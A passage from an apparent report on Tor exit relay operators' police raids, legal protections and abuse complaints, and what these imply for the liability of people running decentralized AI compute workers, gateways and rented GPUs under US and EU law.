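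The police seized no hardware and left with some billing papers for the exit. Kühn described one middle relay as "burnt", presumably because he could no longer trust it after the search. He found the officers better informed and more reasonable than the people who had requested the warrant and the judge who signed it. According to the paperwork, the police hoped the search would help them identify Tor users, but an exit operator cannot identify them.

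Kühn announced that he would no longer let the association use his address while it ran exits. He called a general assembly for 21 September to look for new board members who could provide another address and keep the exits running. The members could also decide to stop running exits, or to dissolve the association and give its money to similar groups. Artikel 5 e.V. still existed that December and referred to "our exit nodes".

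Artikel 5 had also challenged the search warrant in court, and in December, after several delays, it gained access to the case file. The law did not allow the group to publish or quote the file, but *An update regarding the raid in August* (Gero, 2024) described its contents to other relay operators. Police were investigating an unsuccessful attempt to groom a child online in the second quarter of 2024. They had a list of internet addresses the suspect had supposedly used, only one of which belonged to an Artikel 5 exit. Others belonged to exits run by different groups, some of them German. As far as Artikel 5 knew, police had not visited any of those groups.

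Investigators wrote on several pages of the file that they knew the server had never been at the address they searched. They established this before passing the case to the local department that took it over. Prosecutors gave a different account in their response to the complaint. The investigators also noted in advance that the address was a home, not a rented office or server farm, and at least some of them understood how Tor works.

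Gero thought several of those involved had probably not read or understood the whole file, but left readers to decide whether the cause was incompetence or malice. The complaint was still pending at that point, and its later outcome is unclear. All of this comes from the people whose home was searched, and nobody outside the case can check it against the file. But the claims are specific, and Kühn had credited the police where he thought they behaved well.

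If the account is right, it undermines the usual explanation for these raids, that police don't know what Tor is. The investigators already had the relevant facts, so better training and public lists of relays would not have helped. They had also written those facts down, which doesn't fit the forum theory that investigators avoid inconvenient knowledge.

### The cost of being investigated

Operators can lose a great deal even when they aren't legally liable. King got his drives back. Bultmann and Robinson, the Seattle couple, kept all their property but were shaken. Police did not accuse Kühn of a crime, but he was no longer willing to provide the association's address.

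Compensation can cover part of the loss. Replying to Kühn in *Another police raid in Germany*, volker (2024) wrote that police had come to his door at 6 a.m. about two years earlier. He claimed compensation under a German law on unjustified measures in criminal investigations, and recovered part of the value of his seized hardware and part of his lawyer's fees. The process took much of a year.

Weber's costs were far higher, and he faced bankruptcy after the trial. He told LowEndBox that he had paid his lawyer about €6,000 and still owed perhaps €3,000. If that is right, most of the €30,000 that The Local reported must have been court costs.

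A raid can also discourage people whom police never visit from running relays, so Tor loses capacity without anyone breaking the law or being charged. *Afraid of the German Police* describes how Breitner turned off the Tor relay on his own server after German police took several rented servers, some of which ran Tor. He was in Ghana at the time and depended on his server for other things. He thought he ought to keep the relay running, and he apologised to readers for being a coward.

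These cases are a poor guide to how often raids happen, because the public hears about them mainly when an operator or a friend speaks up. Volker's case became public only because he wanted to help Kühn. Another contributor to that thread believed that raids in Germany had been more common ten years earlier, but gave no figures. Tor has thousands of exit relays, and most operators probably never get a visit from the police. Outcomes also vary within a single case, since nobody searched the other German groups in the grooming file.

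### Which precautions work, and for whom?

Anyone who runs an AI worker on a home graphics card might look to exit operators for advice. Even if a worker never contacts outside websites, police could find its owner through a gateway's records or a payment account, much as they found Weber through the company that rented him a server.

#### Keeping the exit out of the home

EFF advises people to run exits in a commercial data centre that supports Tor. King might have avoided the search of his home by doing this, because the IP address in the warrant belonged to his home connection. But this precaution is not enough, because police can ask the data centre who is paying for the relay. Weber and the man in Indianapolis had their relays abroad, and police still searched their homes. The German raid went ahead even though investigators had recorded that the exit was somewhere else.

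People who want to use a graphics card at home can't follow this advice. They can get some of the same protection by blocking the worker from connecting to outside websites, which keeps their home IP address out of a victim's logs.

#### A separate internet address

EFF also recommends giving an exit its own IP address and never sending personal traffic through it, including for people who insist on running one at home. This makes it easier to show afterwards which traffic came from strangers. It does less to prevent a search, because the internet provider's records still connect both addresses to the same customer. GPU owners whose workers need web access could do the same if their provider sells a second address. There is little need for this if the workers only exchange jobs and answers with a gateway.

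#### Labels

An operator can use reverse DNS to give an exit's internet address a name, such as one containing "tor-exit", that anyone who looks up the address will see. Many operators also put a web page at the address to explain what the machine is. EFF suggests also listing the operator's contact details in the public register of internet addresses, where possible, so that complaints go to the operator instead of the provider. Johannes Kepler University used both reverse DNS and a register entry.

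Labels help when an investigator is confused and willing to check them. They could have prevented the search of King's home, but they could not help in the German case, where investigators had already identified the exit and at least some of them understood Tor.

Home GPU owners would find it difficult to label their machines as Tor exit operators do. Many home internet providers don't let customers set reverse DNS, and a worker that accepts no incoming connections can't show visitors a notice page. A network could instead keep a record of its workers' IP addresses, as Tor does for its relays, and let investigators check it. The record would need dates because home IP addresses change. Publishing it would also reveal which households have an AI worker, so a network might prefer to answer individual queries.

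#### A legal entity

Associations can hold the contracts for relays, collect donations and continue when a volunteer leaves. The French group Nos oignons (2025) publishes yearly activity and financial reports so that donors can see how its volunteers use the money. In 2024 it lost a prominent member, Lunar, but donations allowed it to maintain its relays and open new ones. Austrian operators decided to form an association after Weber's conviction, partly to build a legal defence fund and improve communication with the police. Weber believes that a registered company would have escaped conviction under the law at the time.

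An association still needs an address, and Artikel 5 used a board member's home, so its official registration led police there. A rented office might have spared him, although police could still have gone to the homes of the people in charge. On the Tor Project's forum, the contributor who wrote about search warrants asked whether registering a home's internet address to a company would lead police to send a written demand instead of raiding the house. Given the German case, nobody can promise that it would.

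For someone with one graphics card, setting up a company would probably cost more than the card earns. A group of owners could form an association with an office address, or the company that runs a network's gateway could act as the contact for police. Some operators prefer to hide. Weber told LowEndBox that he still runs exits, now through an anonymous offshore company. Anonymity may make an operator harder to raid, but it conflicts with EFF's advice to be as open as possible, and an investigator who does find the operator may be less likely to believe an innocent explanation.

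#### Keeping no logs

A properly configured relay usually has no useful information to give police, and EFF warns that operators who record users' traffic could themselves break US wiretap laws. Keeping no logs therefore protects users and removes one legal risk for operators. Police who expect to find something may still search, as the German warrant shows.

GPU owners can use software that doesn't save prompts or answers, but they need to be more thorough than exit relay operators about keeping data off the disk, because a relay doesn't need to store the traffic it passes on. A worker handles prompts and answers in readable form unless it uses a TEE, and could leave copies in temporary files or error reports. If the worker generates images, one of those copies might be illegal to possess. The same forum contributor, writing about US law, warned that police can use illegal material they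 find in a search even if the search was a mistake.

#### What to keep on the machine, and what to write

Compute networks could easily copy EFF's advice to keep personal files off an exit relay. The advice may be more valuable to GPU owners than to relay operators, because a GPU is often in the computer its owner uses for work or games. Using a separate machine and keeping backups of everything else outside the house would limit the damage if police took the hardware, but the owner could still be without an expensive card for months.

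If police come, EFF recommends asking for a lawyer and staying silent until one is available. Anyone who chooses to answer should tell the truth, because lying to police can cause more trouble than the original matter. EFF tries to help relay operators find a lawyer, including outside the United States, but does not promise to represent them. GPU owners would need to find their own lawyers unless their network offers similar help.

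Weber's case suggests being careful long before that. Exit operators can acknowledge that criminals sometimes use Tor, but Weber went further and recommended it for hosting child abuse images. A GPU owner who advertised a worker as a good place to produce illegal material would create the same kind of evidence. Those messages would still be evidence if the owner joined a network with strict rules or ran the worker through a company.

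## Does the law that protects carriers of traffic protect those who run models?

The rules that protect relay operators cover people who carry or store information that someone else provided. They may not cover people who run models, because a model's answer is usually new. An operator can argue that the answer belongs to the user who asked for it, but judges in the main rulings of 2025 and 2026 mostly attributed AI-written text to the company that ran the model. People who only rent out their machines have a better case for protection.

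### What protects a relay operator

In the United States, the broadest protection comes from Section 230, a 1996 law that covers most civil claims, such as defamation. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", meaning anyone else responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing that information. An exit operator who delivers an extortion threat has no part in writing it, and EFF believes Section 230 protects the Tor network. Operators keep this protection even after they learn about a harmful message, but it does not cover intellectual property claims or federal crimes.

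Copyright has a separate rule, section 512(a) of the US Copyright Act. This safe harbour shields an intermediary from liability for what its users do, under stated conditions. Someone other than the operator must start the transmission, and the system must carry it automatically, without the operator choosing the material or the recipient. The content must arrive unchanged, and the operator may not keep a copy longer than necessary to transmit it.

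A relay easily meets these conditions, but another is hard to apply to Tor. Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that every safe harbour in section 512 requires a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. Tor relays have no accounts to close, and their operators cannot tell one user from another. EFF believes that section 512 protects relays anyway, but knows of no court that has considered the question in a case about Tor.

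The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similar rule for a "mere conduit". Under Article 4, a service that transmits information is not liable for it if the service does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or change the information. The act's preamble gives virtual private networks and wireless access points as examples. It does not mention Tor, though an exit relay does much the same job. Volunteer relay operators have an extra difficulty because the act covers services "normally provided for remuneration" and they charge nothing. They would have to argue that comparable services, such as virtual private networks, usually cost money.

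Article 6 of the DSA protects hosts, which store information for users. A host keeps this protection if it does not know about illegal content, or if it removes the content quickly after finding out. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what a service carries or stores. Courts can still order a service to end a particular infringement.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the forerunners of these rules to Tor in July 2018, in the "Dead Island" case (I ZR 64/17). In 2013, someone had shared the computer game Dead Island over a man's internet connection. The man ran five open Wi-Fi hotspots and two Tor exits on the connection, and he denied sharing the game himself. The rights holder had already warned him twice about the sharing of other works.

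The court made him pay for the rights holder's latest warning letter. Under the law in force in 2013, he should have taken reasonable steps against file sharing once he knew about it, and a lower court had found that he could have blocked file-sharing software on his exits. But in 2017 Germany changed its law to protect people who provide internet access from injunctions as well as damages, so the judges lifted the order to stop the infringement. They sent the case back to decide whether he had to block access instead, which could mean registering users, setting a password or, in an extreme case, shutting off access. A Tor exit can't register its users or give them a password, so its operator might have to block some kinds of traffic or close the exit.

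### What *Cox v. Sony* requires

The US Supreme Court strengthened carriers' position when it decided *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026. Sony and other record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who shared music illegally in 2013 and 2014. Over those two years, Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies a billion dollars. Cox could not use the safe harbour because an appeals court had found that it did not reasonably carry out a policy of closing infringers' accounts.

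All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. To show this intent, a copyright owner must prove that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. The other two justices wanted to keep liability possible when a provider knowingly helps a specific infringer. They agreed that Cox had not done so, because it could not tell who in a household had shared the music.

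A relay operator who does nothing to promote infringement should now win a case of this kind even without the safe harbour. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, a law review comment, reaches the same conclusion about internet providers that only move data from one point to another.

Operators of AI workers gain less from *Cox*, because it concerns contributory liability, the responsibility for helping somebody else infringe. If a worker's model reproduces copyrighted lyrics, a court might decide that the operator made the copy. That would be direct infringement, which requires neither knowledge nor intent. The operator could reply that the user made the copy by asking for it. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2008, holding that cable customers who pressed "record" made the copies stored on the cable company's machines. But those customers chose a particular programme, whereas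 an AI user may receive copyrighted text without asking for it.

The justices also left unchanged the doctrine of vicarious liability, which makes a business liable if it can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. Ochoa notes that most courts treat the power to cut off a user as enough supervision. The appeals court rejected this claim against Cox because Cox's customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A gateway that charges by the token earns a little more from every infringing answer, so that defence would be harder to use. AI Horde, which takes no money for answers, would be in a stronger position.

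### Applying the rules to an AI network

The table below covers workers, gateways and compute landlords. A compute landlord rents out a machine on a market such as Akash and lets the renter decide what to run. Section 512(c) is the US copyright rule for hosts, which must remove infringing material after a valid notice. The entries are predictions, because no court appears to have applied any of these rules to a decentralized AI network.

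| Rule | Tor relay | Worker | Gateway | Compute landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US, most civil claims) | Probably protects | Doubtful for new text or images | Doubtful if it sells the model's answers as its own service | Probably protects |
| Section 512(a) (US copyright, carriers) | Probably protects | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely, because the landlord stores material |
| Section 512(c) (US copyright, hosts) | Not relevant | Unlikely for answers | Possible for files that users upload | Possible, if the landlord meets every condition |
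| DSA Article 4 (EU, mere conduits) | Probably protects | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless it only forwards data | Unlikely, because the landlord stores material |
| DSA Article 6 (EU, hosts) | Not relevant | Unlikely for answers | Possible for files that users upload | Probably protects until the landlord learns of illegal content |

A worker takes in one text and sends out another, so it does not carry information unchanged. The hosting rules cover material that a user provides, so they might protect a worker that briefly stores a prompt, but most complaints will be about the answer.

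A gateway has a slightly better claim to be a carrier, because it can pass on prompts and answers without altering them. Chutes' *Terms of Service* (2026) describes a mode in which the gateway forwards encrypted data it cannot read. But Chutes also supplies the workers' software and sells access to the models, so a court could reasonably see it as the supplier of the answers.

### Who creates a model's answer?

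#### American courts

The argument for protecting operators is that a model produces nothing until a user sends a prompt, and the operator does not decide what the prompt asks for. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that Section 230 extends to generative AI, citing cases in which courts protected automated features that treat all content alike. It also relies on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for recommending Islamic State content. That case is weak support because the justices decided whether Twitter had aided terrorists, not whether Section 230 applied, and because users had supplied the content.

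The opposing argument relies on the words "in whole or in part". Even if the user contributes the idea, whoever runs the model may be partly responsible for the wording, and partial responsibility is enough to lose protection. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not cover AI output. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, though neither man's opinion binds a court.

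*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two cases about investment scams on Facebook, both decided by the same federal judge in California on 24 March 2026. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. The judge dismissed the case under Section 230 because the scammers had made the false statements and Meta had only provided neutral tools for distributing them.

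In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text and generated images. Meta argued that Section 230 protected it here too, but the judge disagreed. He accepted that the tools would not have produced the text without the scammers' instructions, but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta". Goldman suggests the ruling could be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model repeats word for word from its user or sources, but not new text it creates.

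On that reading, a worker that corrects the spelling in a user's letter might keep its protection for nearly all of the letter, but a worker that writes the letter from a one-line description would lose it. The operator may not know which kind of request the worker handled.

The court in *Bouck* ruled on the victims' allegations, without a trial to test what Meta's tools had written. A company can lose the protection of Section 230 and still win, as Meta did in June when the judge found that a federal securities statute barred the claims and dismissed the case. The victims had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta made false statements, but that argument turned their case into a securities claim they could not bring under state law.

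An operator sued for defamation, for example, could argue that they were not at fault because they never saw the text. Meta made a similar argument in *Bouck*, pointing out that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. The judge replied that Meta could not plead ignorance after choosing to use software. Goldman criticises him for dealing so briefly with what a machine "knows". The criticism is fair, but a GPU owner who never reads the model's answers cannot count on a more sympathetic judge.

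Other courts have let cases go ahead. In July 2026 Google failed to end a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI had made about him (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The order did not make Google liable. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, wrote in February that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to this kind of case. Some lawyers expect courts to do so, including Collin Walke, who told Fortune (2025) that judges tend to stretch the law as far as they can to protect platforms. A Senate bill would have denied AI companies the protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

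Section 230 may also protect small operators less than it used to. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt's *section 230* page, argues that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible. A large company can pay for years of litigation, but a lawsuit could ruin someone with one graphics card even if they eventually win.

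#### European courts

In Germany, a publishing house and a related company sued Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam" in January 2026, the summary answered yes and described subscription traps and unexpected bills. It had confused the publisher with other businesses. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first one cited did not mention the publisher.

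In its judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026), the Munich regional court held that the summary was Google's own statement. Google's AI had drawn conclusions in its own words and added advice, and only Google could influence the AI service and its algorithms. The court therefore refused Google the DSA's protection for hosts. It considered whether a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but did not need to decide, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's form and Google had still not compared the summary with its sources.

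The Munich judges banned the false claims and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. An order like this could be especially hard for a small operator to follow. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court thought that switching off one answer was not enough, because the AI might produce something similar again. A GPU owner who did not train the model and cannot see the prompts can do little to prevent that except change the model or shut down.

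Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a case about perfume. Google's AI summaries had named a company's branded perfumes and linked to shops selling cheaper imitations. The court decided that this was not trademark use by Google, because users would see the text as a search aid based on other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that it follows the traditional European distinction between intermediaries and content providers.

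The Berlin ruling helps workers less than it may seem to. It concerned trademark use, which requires more than making a statement. The judges also stressed that the summaries stayed close to the search results and linked every statement to its source. A worker that answers from an open-weight model without searching the web has no such sources to show, so its position is closer to Google's in the Munich case.

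In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI responsible when ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs, in a copyright case brought by GEMA, a German society that represents songwriters. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that its users were responsible, according to Euronews (2025). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court based its decision on OpenAI's control over the process. Control could pass to a user who "provoked" the output, but the simple prompts in this case did not do that. This exception could help an operator whose user worked hard to get around a model's safeguards. It would help much less if the operator had chosen a model without safeguards, since a simple prompt would be enough to get the output.

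The EU's highest court may soon give more guidance. In *Like Company v Google*, a press publisher complains that Google's chatbot reproduced its articles. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the court's Advocate General concluded in 2026 that such reuse may infringe publishers' rights. His opinion advises the judges but does not bind them. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, has urged the judges to be cautious, because the case could set the test for infringement by AI output across Europe.

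### When several parties share the work

Meta, Google and OpenAI each ran the AI service in their case and offered it to the public. In a decentralized network, one party may publish the model, another choose it, a third run it and a fourth sell the answer. No court appears to have decided which of them creates the answer, or whether they all do.

The Munich court's reasoning about Google suggests that whoever controls the service would be liable. On Chutes, that is mainly the company, which supplies the software and decides what the workers run. On AI Horde, operators choose which models to serve, so they have more control and perhaps more liability. A Petals worker holds only some of a model's layers and cannot produce an answer alone. Its owner could argue that this contribution is too small to count, but the phrase "in whole or in part" is broad.

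Another part of the Munich judgment may worry operators more. The judges pointed out that the publisher could not sue the websites Google linked to, because those sites had never made the false claims. If Google had only a limited duty to act, the publisher might have had no remedy. The problem is worse on a network with anonymous users, where a judge who wants to give a victim somebody to sue may choose the gateway or the worker because it is the only party anyone can find.

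Contracts give those who run models only limited protection. Chutes' terms make users responsible for their prompts and for how they use the answers, and require them to cover Chutes' costs if someone sues over their content. But a person defamed by an answer never agreed to those terms and can still sue Chutes. The promise to cover costs also extends to the outside companies that serve some of Chutes' models. It does not name the independent owners of the network's machines, though the terms bar users from holding those owners liable. An owner who is sued may therefore have to pay for their own defence.

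### Why renting out a machine is different

Someone who rents out computing hardware supplies the machine rather than the model's answers. The preamble to the DSA lists cloud computing and web hosting as examples of hosting. Renting out a GPU is close to both, whether the customer installs a language model or an online shop.

The renter supplies the information on the machine, as the hosting rules require. If the model's output defames someone, the landlord can argue that the renter's software produced the statement. Section 230 should work similarly, because the landlord contributes nothing to the text. The argument weakens if the landlord preinstalls a model and advertises what it can produce.

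Chutes sells answers from models it offers itself and also lets customers publish their own code or models, which it calls "User Chutes". Its terms make those customers solely responsible for their code, which Chutes does not review but may remove. If a customer's model produces something illegal, Chutes has a stronger claim to be a host than it would if the model were one it offers itself.

Someone with a single machine may find it difficult to meet the conditions for hosting protection. In the EU, even the smallest hosts must give people a way to report illegal content. To use section 512(c) in the US, a host must register a contact for copyright notices, remove the material identified in a valid notice and close the accounts of repeat infringers. It also must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

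If the renter uses a TEE, the landlord cannot inspect the machine's memory, so the landlord can more easily show that they did not know about illegal content. After a credible complaint, however, the landlord may be unable to remove one file and may have to end the whole rental. A landlord who ignores the complaint because they cannot see inside the machine would risk losing the protection.

### Criminal law

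Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions. The DSA's protections can cover criminal as well as civil liability, but not for a service that deliberately works with a user to break the law. A court that took William Weber's chat messages at face value could have found that he did this.

US law on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and altered images of identifiable children. A separate obscenity law covers drawings and other images even if the child depicted does not exist. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge under that law against a man accused of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home. The judge held that the Constitution protects private possession, but let the charges for producing and distributing the images go ahead. The government appealed the dismissal.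 The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse also covers realistic images of children who do not exist, with some exceptions.

These crimes generally require knowledge, so an operator who doesn't notice that their worker has produced such an image should have a defence. Deliberate ignorance may not be a defence. In a 2011 patent case that Ochoa discusses, the Supreme Court applied an idea from criminal law that treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An operator who suspects that a worker is producing abuse images and then turns off its logs would run a serious legal risk. One who never kept logs, or who uses a TEE because the network requires it, has a more innocent explanation for not knowing.

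Online services in the US that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but they do not have to search for it. Chutes promises in its terms to make these reports. It is less clear whether the duty also applies to the owner of a single worker, because the law was written for companies that provide communication or computing services to the public.

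Some governments are also targeting the tools. In 2025 the British government introduced legislation to criminalise making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The offence would cover a model retrained for that purpose, but not an ordinary image model that somebody could misuse. An operator who knowingly kept such a retrained model on a worker could be guilty before the machine produced any images.

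The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, without the subject's consent. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host user content must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A worker that sends an image to one customer is probably not such a platform, but a gateway that displays users' images in a public gallery might be.

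State laws may reach further, because some cover creating an image as well as publishing it. In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law is too broad. A proposed class action alleges that xAI knowingly lets its chatbot Grok make abuse images of children, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. That lawsuit could help show how courts treat a company that runs an image model, though a GPU owner on a network would have far less control than xAI.

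If a user asks a model on a worker with web access to break into a website, somebody may have committed a crime under the federal hacking law. The Ninth Circuit ruled in summer 2026 that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under that law. According to Techdirt's *negligence* page, the difficult part is deciding which person. The obvious candidate is usually the user who gave the instruction, but investigators may start with the operator if the attack came from the operator's address.

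### Do AI laws reach small operators?

The EU's AI Act has no general exemption for small businesses. It applies to "providers", who develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name, even for free, and to "deployers", who use one under their own authority. A gateway that sells a chatbot under its own brand could be a provider. A GPU owner who earns money from running a worker might count as a deployer, but could argue that the gateway and its customers are the ones using the system. People who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so hobbyists on AI Horde may be exempt.

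For most small operators, the relevant duties concern transparency. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial, and deployers to disclose deepfakes. The exemption for free and open-source systems does not remove these duties. Chutes' terms require customers to add any labels they are legally required to add, but this does not relieve Chutes of duties it may have as a provider.

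The AI Act's heavier obligations for general-purpose models fall on those who develop them, and running a downloaded model does not make someone its developer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for the new version only if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A GPU owner who adjusts a large model at home would use far less than that.

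Hu and Rong object that even the act's open-source exemptions assume an identifiable provider and do not address anonymous developers or software agents that support themselves. This gap matters for the extreme systems they describe, but less for Chutes, which has a registered company and a postal address in Delaware.

The AI Act also leaves the DSA's liability rules in place and does not determine who must pay for a harmful answer, so an operator could comply with every labelling rule and still lose a defamation case. In the AI Overviews case, the Munich court found that the AI Act did not apply to the publisher's civil claim, as TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains.

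American frontier-model laws are much narrower. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers. A worker's operator, a compute landlord or a gateway that only runs other companies' models does not become a frontier developer under the California law, however many people use the service.

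## How are abuse complaints made and answered?

Exit operators get far more complaints by email than visits from the police. Most of the emails concern an attack or a download that the operator did not start and usually cannot stop. The hosting company often gets the complaint first, and it can close the exit if it loses patience.

### From a victim's log to an operator's inbox

Suppose a program uses Tor to try thousands of passwords on a small online shop. The shop's log fills with failed logins from one IP address. The administrator looks up the address in a public register, which lists the responsible company and its email address for abuse complaints. The administrator sends a complaint to that company, usually the exit's hosting company, which forwards it to the exit's operator.

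Often, security software detects failed logins and emails a complaint to the host automatically. Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator who writes as delroth (2024), published one such report that the German host Hetzner had passed on to him. It listed the time and target of each connection attempt. Hetzner said it forwarded these reports automatically and did not require a reply, but expected him to look for a problem and fix it.

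Exit operators mostly answer with form letters, since they didn't send the traffic and don't know who did. Proulx (2017), in *So long and thanks for all the abuse complaints*, quoted the standard reply from an MIT computer science laboratory that ran an exit. The laboratory told complainants that the address belonged to a Tor exit and that acting against it would only send the problem traffic through a different one. Proulx thought no complaint needed more than this reply and a link to instructions for blocking Tor.

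The Tor Project publishes response templates for common complaints. If someone has been guessing passwords, it recommends that the website slow them down with CAPTCHAs. For some kinds of spam, it suggests contacting the webmail service that the spammer used, because the exit does not carry outgoing mail. This advice is sound, but it may not satisfy a website owner who wanted the attack stopped and is instead told how to defend against it.

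The University of Michigan's exit operator promises to consider blocking traffic to a service that complains, and tells complainants where to find a list of exits if they would rather block Tor themselves. In 2017 the US nonprofit Emerald Onion sent its legal FAQ to anyone whose complaint did not concern copyright (*Legal Responses to Tor Abuse Complaints*, 2017). It did not limit the traffic leaving its exits, so it received many complaints about copyright infringement and needed separate documents for them.

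For copyright complaints, EFF has written a template that operators can send to their host, explaining why the law should protect both the operator and the host. EFF also encourages operators to send copies of the complaints to Lumen, a public database of such notices, so that researchers can spot trends.

A complainant or police officer who doubts the operator's explanation can use ExoneraTor, a free tool from the Tor Project, to check whether the IP address belonged to a Tor relay on the date in question. ICE could have used it before searching Nolan King's home. The Tor Project can also provide a signed letter.

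A match in ExoneraTor is good evidence but not proof that the traffic came through Tor, because the relay's operator could have sent it from the same address. ExoneraTor can also miss a relay. Some exits receive Tor traffic at one address and contact websites from another, and a victim sees only the second. A program scans the exits to find that second address. *ExoneraTor results may be incomplete between April 25 and 30, 2019* (Loesing, 2019) reports that a fault in this program left several days of records unreliable.

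### Why the host's patience matters

A small server may earn its host only a few euros a month, and paying an employee to read complaints about it can easily cost more. The host also has to protect the reputation of its other addresses. According to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024), hosts usually take a server down after a few complaints, mostly without any appeal. Osservatorio Nessuno is an Italian group that runs relays, and it was writing during a wave of false complaints, so it may describe hosts as harsher than they normally are.

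The distribution of relays suggests that hosts make a difference. *Analyzing Trends in Tor* (2022) counted 369 relays at Hetzner, only three of them exits, and 399 at the French host OVH, 45 of them exits. But some operators may have kept their exits away from Hetzner out of caution rather than because Hetzner refused them.

Relay operators share their experiences with hosting companies in a list on the Tor Project's website. Some hosts allow relays but not exits. According to a 2021 entry, the German company EUServ allowed exits only on certain dedicated servers, and only if the operator had a separate block of addresses and published contact details for complaints and for the police. These conditions direct complaints to the operator, which saves the host most of the work of handling them.

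An operator can lose a server even after choosing a friendly host, because the host's permission may not help much if another company controls the network. Alain (2026) had three exits with OneProvider, a host with a good reputation among relay operators, and rented a fourth server in the Netherlands. OneProvider had apparently begun to use machines from another company, Scaleway, and the new server was suspended in less than 24 hours. Alain complained that he also had to pay $100 to a blocklist, and he moved to a different host.

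Operators sometimes keep an exit running by stopping the complaints instead of the abuse. In the discussion that Proulx took part in, teor (2017) described a host that had become worried about the number of complaints. The operators went through their old emails and blocked their exit from reaching each complainant's address. After they had added about 30 of these blocks, the complaints nearly stopped.

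People who run AI workers at home depend on their internet provider in the same way if their models can open web pages. The provider would receive the complaints and could cut off the whole household.

### What the complaints are about

The most detailed count of abuse complaints is almost ten years old. Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues obtained complaint emails from four exit operators and set up ten exits of their own to see what complaints they would receive (*Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, 2017).

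Almost all the emails came from Torservers.net, a group that ran an estimated 10 to 20 exits. Between June 2010 and April 2016 it received 2,987,017 complaints, roughly 1,400 a day. Of these, 99.7% alleged copyright infringement, nearly always through the file-sharing system BitTorrent, and one IP address sent more than a million of them. All the other exits in the study received 12 copyright complaints in total. Singh and colleagues suggest that such complaints became rare because Tor's default settings now block the channels BitTorrent normally uses. The total therefore depends more on how many complaints a few copyright firms send than on how much crime happens on Tor.

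The remaining 8,370 emails give a better picture of what troubled the people who ran websites and networks.

| Subject of the complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| Network abuse, such as flooding a site with traffic | 38.0% |
| Attempts to break in, including password guessing | 26.5% |
| Automated scanning for weaknesses or content | 14.2% |
| Spam | 9.0% |
| Harassment, including threats and obscenity | 1.1% |
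| Other, including encrypted emails that nobody could read | 11.3% |

Even here, a few senders had a large effect. About 15% of the network abuse complaints came from Icecat, a publisher of product information. Child abuse images prompted several of the police searches, but the table has no category for them, perhaps because people who find such images report them to the police.

About a third of the emails warned that the sender would block the exit, most often temporarily. Fewer than 1% asked the operator to stop the exit from reaching the sender's website, even though that is one of the few requests an operator can grant.

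Faster exits attracted more complaints, but stricter limits on the kinds of traffic an exit would carry made no measurable difference. Singh and colleagues' own exits received about 5.5 complaints a day while serving an estimated 3,000 users at a time, or 182 complaints per 100,000 users. The same calculation for one long-running exit gives less than one complaint per 100,000 users. Tor software chooses exits largely at random, so differences in users' behaviour can hardly explain such a wide gap. Some operators may have lost or deleted complaint emails, and the study left out complaints sent only to a host. A single email can also report thousands of password attempts, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the volume of abuse.

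### Websites that block Tor

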